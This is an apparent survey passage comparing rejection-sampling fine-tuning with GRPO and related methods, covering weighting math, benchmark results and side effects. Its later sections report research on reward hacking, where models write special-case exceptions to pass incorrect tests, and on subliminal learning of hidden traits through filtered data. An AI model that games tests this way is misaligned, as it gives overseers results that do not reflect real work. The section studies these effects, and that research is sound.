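Training on filtered samples from specialist models can combine their skills in one model without merging weights. Meta did this on a small scale with Llama 3. It trained a code expert on another trillion tokens, mostly code, and used the expert to generate candidates for coding prompts. It then added the selected candidates to the general model's fine-tuning data.

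*MintAct* (2026) describes a model that operates phones, desktop computers and websites and uses tools for working with images. The team used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of these four domains. Each specialist then attempted tasks from its domain, and the team fine-tuned a single model on the attempts that a strong vision-language model judged successful.

| Domain | Attempts per task | Successful attempts kept |
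|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 1 | about 37,800 |
| Desktop | 1 | about 21,000 |
| Web | 1 | about 7,000 |
| Visual tool use | 4 | about 24,000 |

With one attempt per task, the judge can only accept or reject that attempt, not choose the best of several. The team made four attempts for visual tool use because it needed more correct examples.

Each of the four domains supplied a quarter of the training mix, so an average web example counted more than five times as much as an average mobile one. Balancing keeps the domain with the least data from being underrepresented, but it raises the risk of overfitting to a small set of web tasks. The team reports better performance in all four domains.

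Merging specialists through data has some practical advantages over merging their weights. The specialists can have different architectures, and engineers can inspect the examples or change the balance between domains before training. The data can also train other models. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, although this was distillation from a stronger model rather than self-training.

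### How common the stage is

Lambert describes rejection sampling as among the "most widely used yet least documented" methods, so nobody knows exactly how common the stage is. According to his textbook, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed DeepSeek-R1's recipe.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the team added successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to its SFT data. Tencent had avoided using such attempts directly. Without a comparison on the same model, it's hard to know whether the extra sampling and filtering were worthwhile.

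Rejection sampling is also useful when outputs are slow to evaluate. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and it proposed rejection sampling on software data as one solution for later versions. Reinforcement learning needs new scores throughout training to update the model, whereas rejection sampling can finish all the scoring before training on the selected samples begins.

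These examples come from developers who published their methods, so they provide little evidence of how often companies use the stage in models whose training is secret.

### Does the filter still matter after reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning might erase any advantage that a model gains from better SFT data. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* tests this by choosing the reasoning for SFT in several ways, then giving every version of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 recommendation model the same GRPO training. The table shows how often each version ranked the correct video game first after GRPO.

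| Reasoning used for SFT | Correct item ranked first |
|---|---|
| Single sample, no choice | 2.47% |
| Random choice from five | 2.41% |
| First of five to pass a minimum score | 2.48% |
| Best of three | 2.77% |
| Best of five | 4.43% |

The best-of-five model ranked the right game first in about 272 of 6,142 test cases (4.4%), compared with 148 (2.4%) for the random choice. Before GRPO its rate was only 1.03%, so testing it then would have missed most of its eventual ability.

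The size of the advantage is doubtful, though. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points from one candidate to three and by 1.66 points from three to five, whereas extra candidates usually bring diminishing returns. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the second gain.

GPT-5.4 wrote all the candidates, so the experiment tested the selection of a teacher's examples, not self-training. Only the choice of examples varied, and every run included the SFT stage, so testing the stage itself would require another run without it.

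## Filtering compared with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO a common choice for training on tasks with a checker, and from 2025 researchers compared filtering with GRPO more often than with PPO. Filtering and GRPO both sample several answers to a prompt from the model and check them. They differ in how much weight each answer gets in training, and usually in how often the model generates new answers.

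### How GRPO weights a group of answers

Filtering gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0. GRPO samples a group of $N$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. A positive weight raises the probability of the answer's tokens, and a negative weight lowers it.

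Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive weights add up to about 3.46, and the six negative ones to about −3.46.

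| Correct answers out of eight | GRPO weight, each correct answer | GRPO weight, each wrong answer | Total positive weight, GRPO | Total weight, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 | 2 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 8 |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero. (Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from prompts it solves some of the time but not always. Filtering also discards a group with no correct answer, but it gives the most weight to prompts the model always solves.

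At the first update, a prompt with pass rate $p$ contributes $\nabla p$ to the expected gradient of filtering that keeps every correct answer, and $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to that of GRPO with a large group. The two methods therefore start in the same direction on any single prompt, but GRPO multiplies the contribution by 3.3 at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and by 2 at 0.5. If GRPO does better than filtering, the reason must be this reweighting of prompts, a less noisy gradient, or what happens after the first update.

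GRPO uses PPO's clipping for later updates. Let $s_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With the usual limit of $\epsilon=0.2$, the clipped term for a token in a correct answer no longer raises that token's probability once $s_t$ exceeds 1.2.

### RAFT with clipping

RAFT becomes very similar to GRPO if it uses the same clipping. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, called this version RAFT++. For each token of a correct answer, it maximizes

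$$\min\big(s_t,\ \text{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)$$

which equals $s_t$ up to a ceiling of $1+\epsilon$. RAFT++ is in effect GRPO with the wrong answers deleted and the correct ones all weighted equally.

The team trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

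| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| DPO, repeated with new samples | 48.8% | not reported |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points with Qwen and 0.8 with Llama. RAFT++ adds importance weights and clipping to RAFT, and these made a bigger difference, 3.8 points with Qwen and 1.7 with Llama. Clipping was essential, because importance weights without it did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, which makes their comparison fairer than most earlier ones, but they give no error ranges, so the smallest differences may be noise.

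RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of RAFT++ also fell much faster than GRPO's over the same period. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training only on correct answers makes the model's output less varied, so it finds fewer new solutions.

To test this, they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 on the Llama model. The upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. Under the original limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can't reach because probabilities don't exceed 1. With the higher limit, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ earned more reward late in training. This suggests that some of the loss of variety can be avoided without training on wrong answers.

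### Does GRPO's advantage come from dropping prompts?

Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beats REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. Their version of REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of +1 and wrong answers −1, so when a prompt has four wrong answers, training pushes the model away from all four without showing it a better one. They trained the Llama model with different parts of the data removed and tracked the reward.

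In "A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning: from Rejection Sampling to Reinforce", removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong gave the largest improvement, while removing prompts whose answers were all correct did little. Removing both, a variant called Reinforce-Rej, gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. The paper concludes that GRPO's main advantage is that it discards prompts with no correct answer.

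One of their results is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They also tried subtracting each prompt's mean reward, which gives answers to an all-wrong prompt a weight of zero, just as removing the prompt does. This variant didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Something besides the all-wrong prompts must have mattered, perhaps the weighting of correct and wrong answers to the remaining prompts.

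The experiment also addresses GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, not its advantage over filtering. RAFT++ already ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, so dropping those prompts can't explain why GRPO eventually overtook it.

### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the opposite approach, in which a model discards its correct answers and learns only from its wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B this way on the 7,500 MATH training problems, sampling eight new answers each time they used a problem. They also trained a version of each model that learned only from correct answers.

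With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the untrained model's when k was greater than eight. Training on wrong answers raised pass@1 almost as much as PPO and GRPO did, and generally beat both at 256 attempts. With Qwen3-4B, training on correct answers didn't help, while training on wrong answers raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO.

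The gradient explains how penalties alone can help. In the earlier example, a model gives the wrong answers A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the correct answers C and D 0.15 and 0.05. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for how the logits of tokens change. If we apply it to these four answers instead, the logits change as follows, up to a constant factor.

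| Update | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (correct) | D (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward C | −0.075 | −0.045 | +0.128 | −0.008 |
| Penalize A | −0.250 | +0.150 | +0.075 | +0.025 |

Rewarding C lowers the probability of D, which is also correct. Penalizing A preserves more variety because it raises the probability of both correct answers. But it raises the wrong answer B most, because the remaining answers gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so training must then sample and penalize B too. The method therefore depends on the model already giving good alternatives high probability, and Zhu and colleagues say that it refines existing knowledge more than it adds new behaviour.

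Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) later found that this result doesn't hold for every model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they compared both one-sided methods with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on three models. Training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO at pass@32 only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models Zhu and colleagues had used. With a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each one-sided method harmed reasoning.

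Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess without reasoning first when it was trained only on correct answers. When training only penalized wrong answers, its reward fluctuated and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. The penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of that probability went to irrelevant ones.

Tang and colleagues got the best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training on both correct and wrong answers, giving the correct ones half their usual weight relative to the wrong ones. *ResRL* (2026) points out that correct and wrong answers share many tokens, including valid reasoning steps, so penalizing a whole wrong answer also discourages its good parts. Setlur and colleagues had made a similar objection to DPO.

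### A controlled comparison with few prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) reported a much larger gap between GRPO and filtering than Xiong and colleagues had found. GRPO ignores prompts that the model always or never solves, so its advantage might come from training only on the prompts that remain. If so, filtering should do about as well on those same prompts.

The experiment used one family of synthetic counting problems. A typical problem takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits, and asks for the median. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with LoRA training and three random seeds for each main condition. There were three sets of training prompts:

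- Easy: 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts.
- Mixed: 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- Curated: the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved between one and seven times out of eight.

For filtering, the base model generated 192 answers to each prompt in a single round, and training used all the correct ones after exact duplicates were removed. Chaudhry calls this RFT, although it omits the human-written solutions that Yuan and colleagues had included. GRPO ran for 300 steps, sampling eight new answers to each of eight prompts at every step. On the easy and mixed sets, each method therefore sampled 19,200 answers.

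Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 trial runs but did not tune GRPO, using a published recipe with a few changes. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks its most probable next token. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |

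Of the three comparisons, Chaudhry registered only the curated one before training began, with predictions and a criterion for success. On the curated set, GRPO sampled 19,200 answers and RFT sampled 14,016. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results, but both methods sampled equally in them and the gaps were similar, so GRPO's extra sampling probably doesn't explain the result on the curated set.

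Contrary to the prediction, better prompts didn't recover most of GRPO's advantage. RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed ones. Re-evaluating the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the result shows that curation didn't help but doesn't establish that it did harm. GRPO didn't benefit from curation either, which is expected if it already ignores uninformative prompts. On the mixed set, the share of groups whose answers all earned the same reward rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% by the end.

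Most of GRPO's gain on the curated and mixed prompts came from hard problems. The model trained with GRPO on the mixed set solved 58% of the hard test problems, compared with 29% for the base model and no more than 30% for any of the RFT models. RFT had few hard examples to learn from, because hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept (7.5%).

### More reliable, but no wider

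Chaudhry also tried three rounds of filtering on the curated prompts, sampling 64 answers per prompt in each round and using the newly trained model for rounds two and three. This raised accuracy to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The three-round version also trained for more steps on more examples, so fresher samples may not account for the whole gain.

None of the methods made the model solve more problems when it had many attempts. On 100 test problems, pass@64 was 98.0% for the base model, 94.0% to 96.3% for single-round RFT, and 95.7% to 96.7% for GRPO. These differences are within the uncertainty of such a small test. GRPO did make the model more reliable, raising the share of correct answers at a temperature of 1.0 from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%.

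RFT also raised this average, to between 51% and 54%. In a control run that used GRPO to reward the model only for finishing and stating an explicit answer, right or wrong, the average rose to 60.3%, which suggests that RFT may mainly have taught the model to finish its answers properly.

With so little room above 98%, this experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning ever widens the range of problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes that question as open and cites many papers on each side. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, suggest that the answer depends partly on the reward. They trained models to produce a particular movie quotation. With a right-or-wrong reward, Qwen2-7B started out producing the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress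 for 40 steps, and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

Filtering by correctness has the same limit because it also needs at least one success. Clay and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a behaviour with almost no initial probability if the reward gave enough partial credit, such as a score for how close the text was to the quotation. A filter that keeps the best candidate could also use partial credit, but Clay and colleagues didn't compare training algorithms.

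### Why the two comparisons can both be right

Xiong and colleagues found that filtering nearly equalled GRPO, while Chaudhry found it about ten points behind. The results probably differ mainly because of how often the model generated new samples. Xiong and colleagues' filtering method, RAFT++, sampled from the current model at every iteration, as GRPO did. Chaudhry's RFT sampled once from the base model and then trained on those answers for four or eight epochs. Training on old answers keeps pulling the model toward its earlier output, so the model must sample again to build on its progress.

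Chaudhry favours this explanation and says the two results don't conflict. The partial recovery with three rounds supports it, as does earlier evidence from Zhong and colleagues that new rounds help more than extra samples from the first model. But GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, and Chaudhry didn't test filtering with that many refreshes.

The studies also differ in how often the models saw the same problems. At 1,024 problems per iteration, Xiong and colleagues would have needed about 840 iterations to go through their collection once, so overfitting to particular problems was unlikely. Chaudhry's models saw the same 73 or 100 prompts throughout. RFT also kept every correct answer, with no limit per prompt, and Chaudhry notes that a cap or more balanced sampling might have narrowed the gap. ReST-EM capped solutions at ten per problem to prevent this kind of imbalance.

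Chaudhry's result applies most directly to small sets of prompts and single-round filtering. It comes from one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO's longer answers hit the length limit more often, and cut-off answers counted as failures. On the main test, GRPO still led even when Chaudhry counted every cut-off RFT answer as correct. On a harder test with larger ranges and more steps, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, too many to draw a conclusion.

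An early appeal of RAFT was that engineers could run sampling, scoring and training as separate jobs. Filtering loses this advantage if it needs frequent sampling, because a filter that generates new samples at every step has to alternate between generation and training as often as GRPO does. Filtering would still be somewhat simpler, but GRPO already works without a critic, so the two methods would need much the same software.

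### Penalizing wrong answers without new samples

Another option is to keep the single draw of samples and make some use of the wrong answers. A negative weight in the SFT loss would let their log-probability fall without limit, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, replaced the logarithm for wrong answers with the probability itself:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{correct}} r\log\pi(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{\text{wrong}} r\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

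They set $r$ to 1 for correct answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. A wrong answer can then add at most 0.2 to the loss, and it adds nothing when its probability is zero. The gradient of $\pi$ is $\pi\nabla\log\pi$, so the penalty shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

Taken literally, the formula would have almost no effect on long answers. If each token in a 300-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $2\times10^{-14}$, and its penalty would be just as small. The method makes more sense if the penalty applies to each token's probability, as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues.

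Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 or 4,000 mathematics problems and trained three small Qwen models on the results. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was about 2 to 11 points higher with their method than with RFT, and the gain was less than 4 points in five of the six comparisons.

The 11-point gain may have more to do with the baseline. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RFT reached 25.6% when trained on 15,941 correct answers to MATH problems, but 35.9% when trained on 11,235 correct answers from another dataset. The paper also claims a 19.1-point gain in pass@8 for the same model trained on MATH. That figure looks unreliable because the RFT scores behind it are identical to a different model's average-accuracy scores, apparently through a copying error.

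RFT also used a learning rate five times higher than RIFT's, so the wrong answers may not explain the whole difference even in the other comparisons. RIFT's memory advantage over DPO is clearer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RIFT's peak memory use was about 20 gigabytes, compared with 18 for RFT and 43 for DPO, which has to load a reference model. Liu and colleagues didn't compare RIFT with GRPO.

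They tried GRPO's standardized rewards as weights in their own loss. Average accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 37.5% for the fixed weights, a difference within the variation between runs. GRPO's weighting alone had no visible benefit on answers sampled once, which again suggests that much of GRPO's strength depends on sampling during training.

### Keeping the good steps of failed attempts

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, such as reading files, editing them and running tests. If the final tests fail, ordinary filtering discards every step. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, kept the useful ones:

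1. Collect successful and failed attempts at coding tasks.
2. Have another language model label each step of the failed attempts as good, unnecessary or harmful.
3. Train on all steps of the successful attempts and on the good and unnecessary steps of the failed ones.
4. Leave harmful steps in the text that the model reads, but omit them from the loss.

The model therefore sees mistakes and learns how to continue after them, but doesn't learn to make them.

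The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts from an existing dataset. Another model had produced the attempts, so this was distillation. They tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.0% |
| All steps of all 10,000 attempts | 28.5% |
| Successful attempts only (ordinary filtering) | 30.9% |
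| Successful attempts and failed ones without harmful steps | 32.2% |

Ordinary filtering gained 2.4 points over training on everything, and step rejection gained 3.7. Step rejection beat ordinary filtering by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3).

Failed attempts were fairly good training data even without the labels. Models trained only on the 5,000 failures, with every step included, resolved 28.5% of issues on average. Omitting the harmful steps raised this to 29.7%. Many failures evidently contain a lot of competent work, at least when a strong model produced them.

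On 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, the labelling model found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not. Applying the same labels to successful attempts as well lowered the result to 29.4%. Labelling 5,000 attempts cost $660, much less than running a coding agent throughout reinforcement learning.

Step rejection also trained on twice as many attempts as ordinary filtering. The original dataset had nearly 10,000 successful attempts, so Slinko and colleagues could have compared adding 5,000 failures with adding almost as many successes. They didn't, so the result shows that cleaned-up failures are useful when no more successes are available, but not that they are as good as more successes.

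### What SFT and reinforcement learning each contribute

Filtering and GRPO often appear in the same pipeline, so it matters what each stage can add. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied SFT followed by GRPO on an artificial arithmetic task. Each problem required either computing the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number or finding the starting number from the result.

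A model could solve either type by working forward through the operations or by undoing them from the end, but forward reasoning suited the first type and backward reasoning the second. The team fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on examples of one method or both, using problems with 2 to 5 steps. They then trained each copy with GRPO on problems of that length or on harder ones. The table shows accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps.

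| Reasoning in the SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

At first, the model that had learned both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of GRPO, it had learned to match the method to the problem, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. The other models lacked one of the methods, and GRPO never taught it to them.

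They call the second effect strategy improvement, which means carrying out a known method more reliably. It was slower and occurred only when GRPO used harder problems than SFT had. In a related experiment, GRPO taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems if the SFT data had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could solve the individual problems.

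Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't test filtering, but their figures suggest that it could do much of the selection between forward and backward reasoning. On the first type of problem, forward reasoning succeeded 97.1% of the time after SFT and backward reasoning 11.9%. If a model used each half the time, 89% of its correct answers would use forward reasoning. If the model were then trained to match those answers exactly and its new answers were filtered again, the share would rise to about 98%.

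Improving on harder problems would be more difficult with filtering. Backward reasoning solved 38.9% of the longer problems of the second type before GRPO and 96.0% afterwards, so filtering would at least have left correct answers to train on. But in Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO gained most on hard problems, where single-round filtering gained nothing.

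## Side effects of training on filtered outputs

A filter checks a response for one thing, but the model learns from the whole response. The RAFT and ReST papers both mention that sampling finishes before training begins, so engineers can inspect the training data for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

### Reading the data before training

Dong et al. and Gulcehre et al. present the ability to read the data as an advantage of their designs, not as an experimental finding.

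Reading the filtered responses catches some problems. Dong and colleagues suggest looking at the first batch to check that the sampling temperature isn't too high. A reader would also have noticed the friendly, empty phrases that a model trained with RRHF learned when it sampled too often.

Smaller errors are harder to see. When ReST's reward scores and human ratings diverged, Gulcehre and colleagues proposed collecting new human ratings rather than reading the data more closely.

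The amount of data also makes hacks easy to miss. A round of RAFT keeps 2,048 responses. If 1% of them contain a hack, someone who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Engineers can save and read PPO's responses too, but filtering also adds a pause in which they can remove bad examples or repair the reward model before the policy changes. A method that samples at every step, such as RAFT++, loses most of this advantage.

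### How selection concentrates a trait

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate answers are long, and that the reward model overrates long answers, which are no better than short ones. If a reward threshold passes 10% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones, it keeps 80 short answers and 60 long ones. Long answers then make up 43% of the filtered set, compared with 20% of the candidates.

If $s$ is the share of candidates with a trait, and $a$ and $b$ are the pass rates with and without it, the share $s'$ among the kept responses satisfies

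$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

In the example, the odds go from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. With normally distributed scores, a bonus of 0.76 standard deviations is enough to do this. The same bonus matters more when the filter is stricter:

| Short answers that pass | Long answers that pass | Long answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 28% |
| 10% | 30% | 43% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 59% |

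The effect also compounds with each round. If the model learned to match the kept answers exactly, and engineers raised the threshold each round to hold the pass rates at 10% for short answers and 30% for long ones, long answers would make up 69% of the kept data in the second round and 87% in the third.

Someone reading the kept answers one at a time might find nothing wrong, since a long answer isn't an error. Comparing them with the rejected answers would help, because only 16% of the rejected answers are long. But engineers would have to save the rejected answers and think to measure length.

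PPO applies the same pressure because it makes outputs with above-average reward more likely. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with both best-of-N and PPO.

### Measured changes in length

In RAFT's main dialogue experiment, the RAFT model's responses were 7% longer than the SFT model's, while the PPO model's were 12% shorter. When Dong and colleagues applied RAFT to GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller model, its responses grew by 14%.

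The reward model could have learned to favour length from its training data, in which the replies that people preferred were 7% longer on average than the ones they rejected. However, selecting from more candidates didn't lengthen the responses further. At a temperature of 0.85, RAFT's responses were 8% longer than the SFT model's with 8 candidates per prompt but only 3% longer with 32, even though the reward was higher with 32. If RAFT had mostly been exploiting a preference for length, the responses would probably have been longer with 32 candidates than with 8.

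AlpacaFarm found the reverse, with PPO producing much longer responses than filtering. The effect on length therefore seems to depend on the reward model and the set-up as well as the algorithm. A reward model might also overrate a confident tone, but Dong and colleagues' metrics didn't cover tone.

### Hack-free examples that taught a model to hack

Reward hacking may have causes other than a flawed scorer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce it with a filter that let no hacks through. They used coding problems with one incorrect test case each. A program had to make an exception for that case to pass every test, and they counted any such exception as a hack.

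Azarbal and colleagues followed three steps:

1. Sample solutions from GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to pass the tests even if this requires special exceptions.
2. Remove the hacks.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the remaining solutions, with the instruction deleted from the prompt.

The model hacked 28% of the time when given the instruction. The team sampled ten solutions per problem, used a language model to judge which were free of hacks, and removed two or three hacks it missed. The final dataset contained 146 examples.

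The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the baseline on new problems of the same kind. A control model, trained on hack-free solutions with the instruction left in the prompt, hacked less often than it had before training. The hack rates appear only in charts.

They attribute the increase to the reasoning that preceded the code. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the kept examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and recognized that one was wrong in 20%. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model wrote that it could add a condition to pass the incorrect test, but then wrote a correct program. The filter kept this example because the program didn't exploit the test, and training then made that kind of reasoning more likely on other problems.

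The team also fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before the fine-tuning. Each model hacked more when the team deleted the instruction than when they kept it.

### Objections to the experiment

One commenter suggested that the filter might have skewed the dataset by removing the problems on which hacking was most natural. Azarbal replied that drawing ten solutions per problem largely prevents this. Even if the model hacked a problem 90% of the time, ten draws would include at least one honest solution 65% of the time.

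Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on their hack-free data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. Another commenter called this comparison misleading, which seems right. Ordinary training kept the instruction to hack in the prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to, whereas the model trained on hack-free data had to hack without being told.

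Turner considers the result a success for the view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A commenter pointed out that the experiment supports a narrower claim, that training on a line of written reasoning makes the model write such reasoning more often. Training may not strengthen the internal computation that originally produced the text, because the model might learn to write the same words in another way.

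Several people asked for a version trained on the code alone, without the reasoning, and expected most of the effect to disappear. Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. The experiment also didn't include PPO or GRPO, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

The control is the more relevant result for ordinary filtered self-training, because engineers normally sample and train with the same prompt. But some change the prompt between sampling and training. Meta deleted its safety instruction before training Llama 2-Chat on the resulting responses, and Dong and colleagues suggest adding context to prompts when sampling for RAFT. The instruction or added context can then influence parts of the response that the filter doesn't check.

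The team found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it almost certainly isn't why current frontier models hack.

### Traits in unrelated text

A careful reader could have seen the suspicious reasoning in the coding experiment. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any response that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

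Subliminal learning is not expected to work when the teacher and student start from different base models, so Azarbal and colleagues took the higher hack rates in other models as evidence that the visible reasoning at least partly caused their result.

Filtered self-training usually meets the condition that teacher and student share a starting point. When a model trains on its own latest samples, it has no separate teacher to pick up a new trait from. But ReST-EM and Llama 2-Chat restarted from a pretrained model and trained it on samples from a fine-tuned version. If the fine-tuned version had picked up a trait, restarting would remove it from the weights, but training on the samples could in principle bring it back.

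Later work makes this seem less likely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models and 10,000 examples per dataset. They varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which determines the number of trainable weights. The effect was strongest at a middle rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

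The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With a rank of 32 and Qwen's default system prompt, training raised the share of responses that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. When Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt during testing, the share was only 12.9%.

These results don't settle what happens in large commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. The experiments also used deliberately biased teachers and simple preferences, so they show that a filter can miss a trait but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

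### The alignment tax

A model can also lose abilities that the scorer doesn't measure, as Llama 2-Chat lost its skill at rhyming. When training on human preferences causes such losses, researchers call them the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues measured this tax for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then ran several rounds of best-of-N selection on Anthropic's dialogue data. Between rounds, they tested the model on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

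As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Common-sense accuracy improved at first and then fell.

The team tried early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and LoRA. Each reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. The best compromise came from model averaging, which mixes the weights from before preference training, $\theta_0$, with the weights from after it, $\theta$:

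$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging needs no further training, so engineers can try many values of $\alpha$ on a finished model. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 and report that it reduced the tax without hurting alignment performance. This result is surprising because, by their formula, the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that all the remedies reduced reward somewhat.

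They then averaged one part of the network at a time. Averaging only the first 8 of its 26 layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. They attribute this to early layers representing basic features of language that all the tasks use, so that combining two versions gives the model a more varied set of features. Choosing a separate averaging ratio for each third of the network gave a better compromise than using a single ratio.

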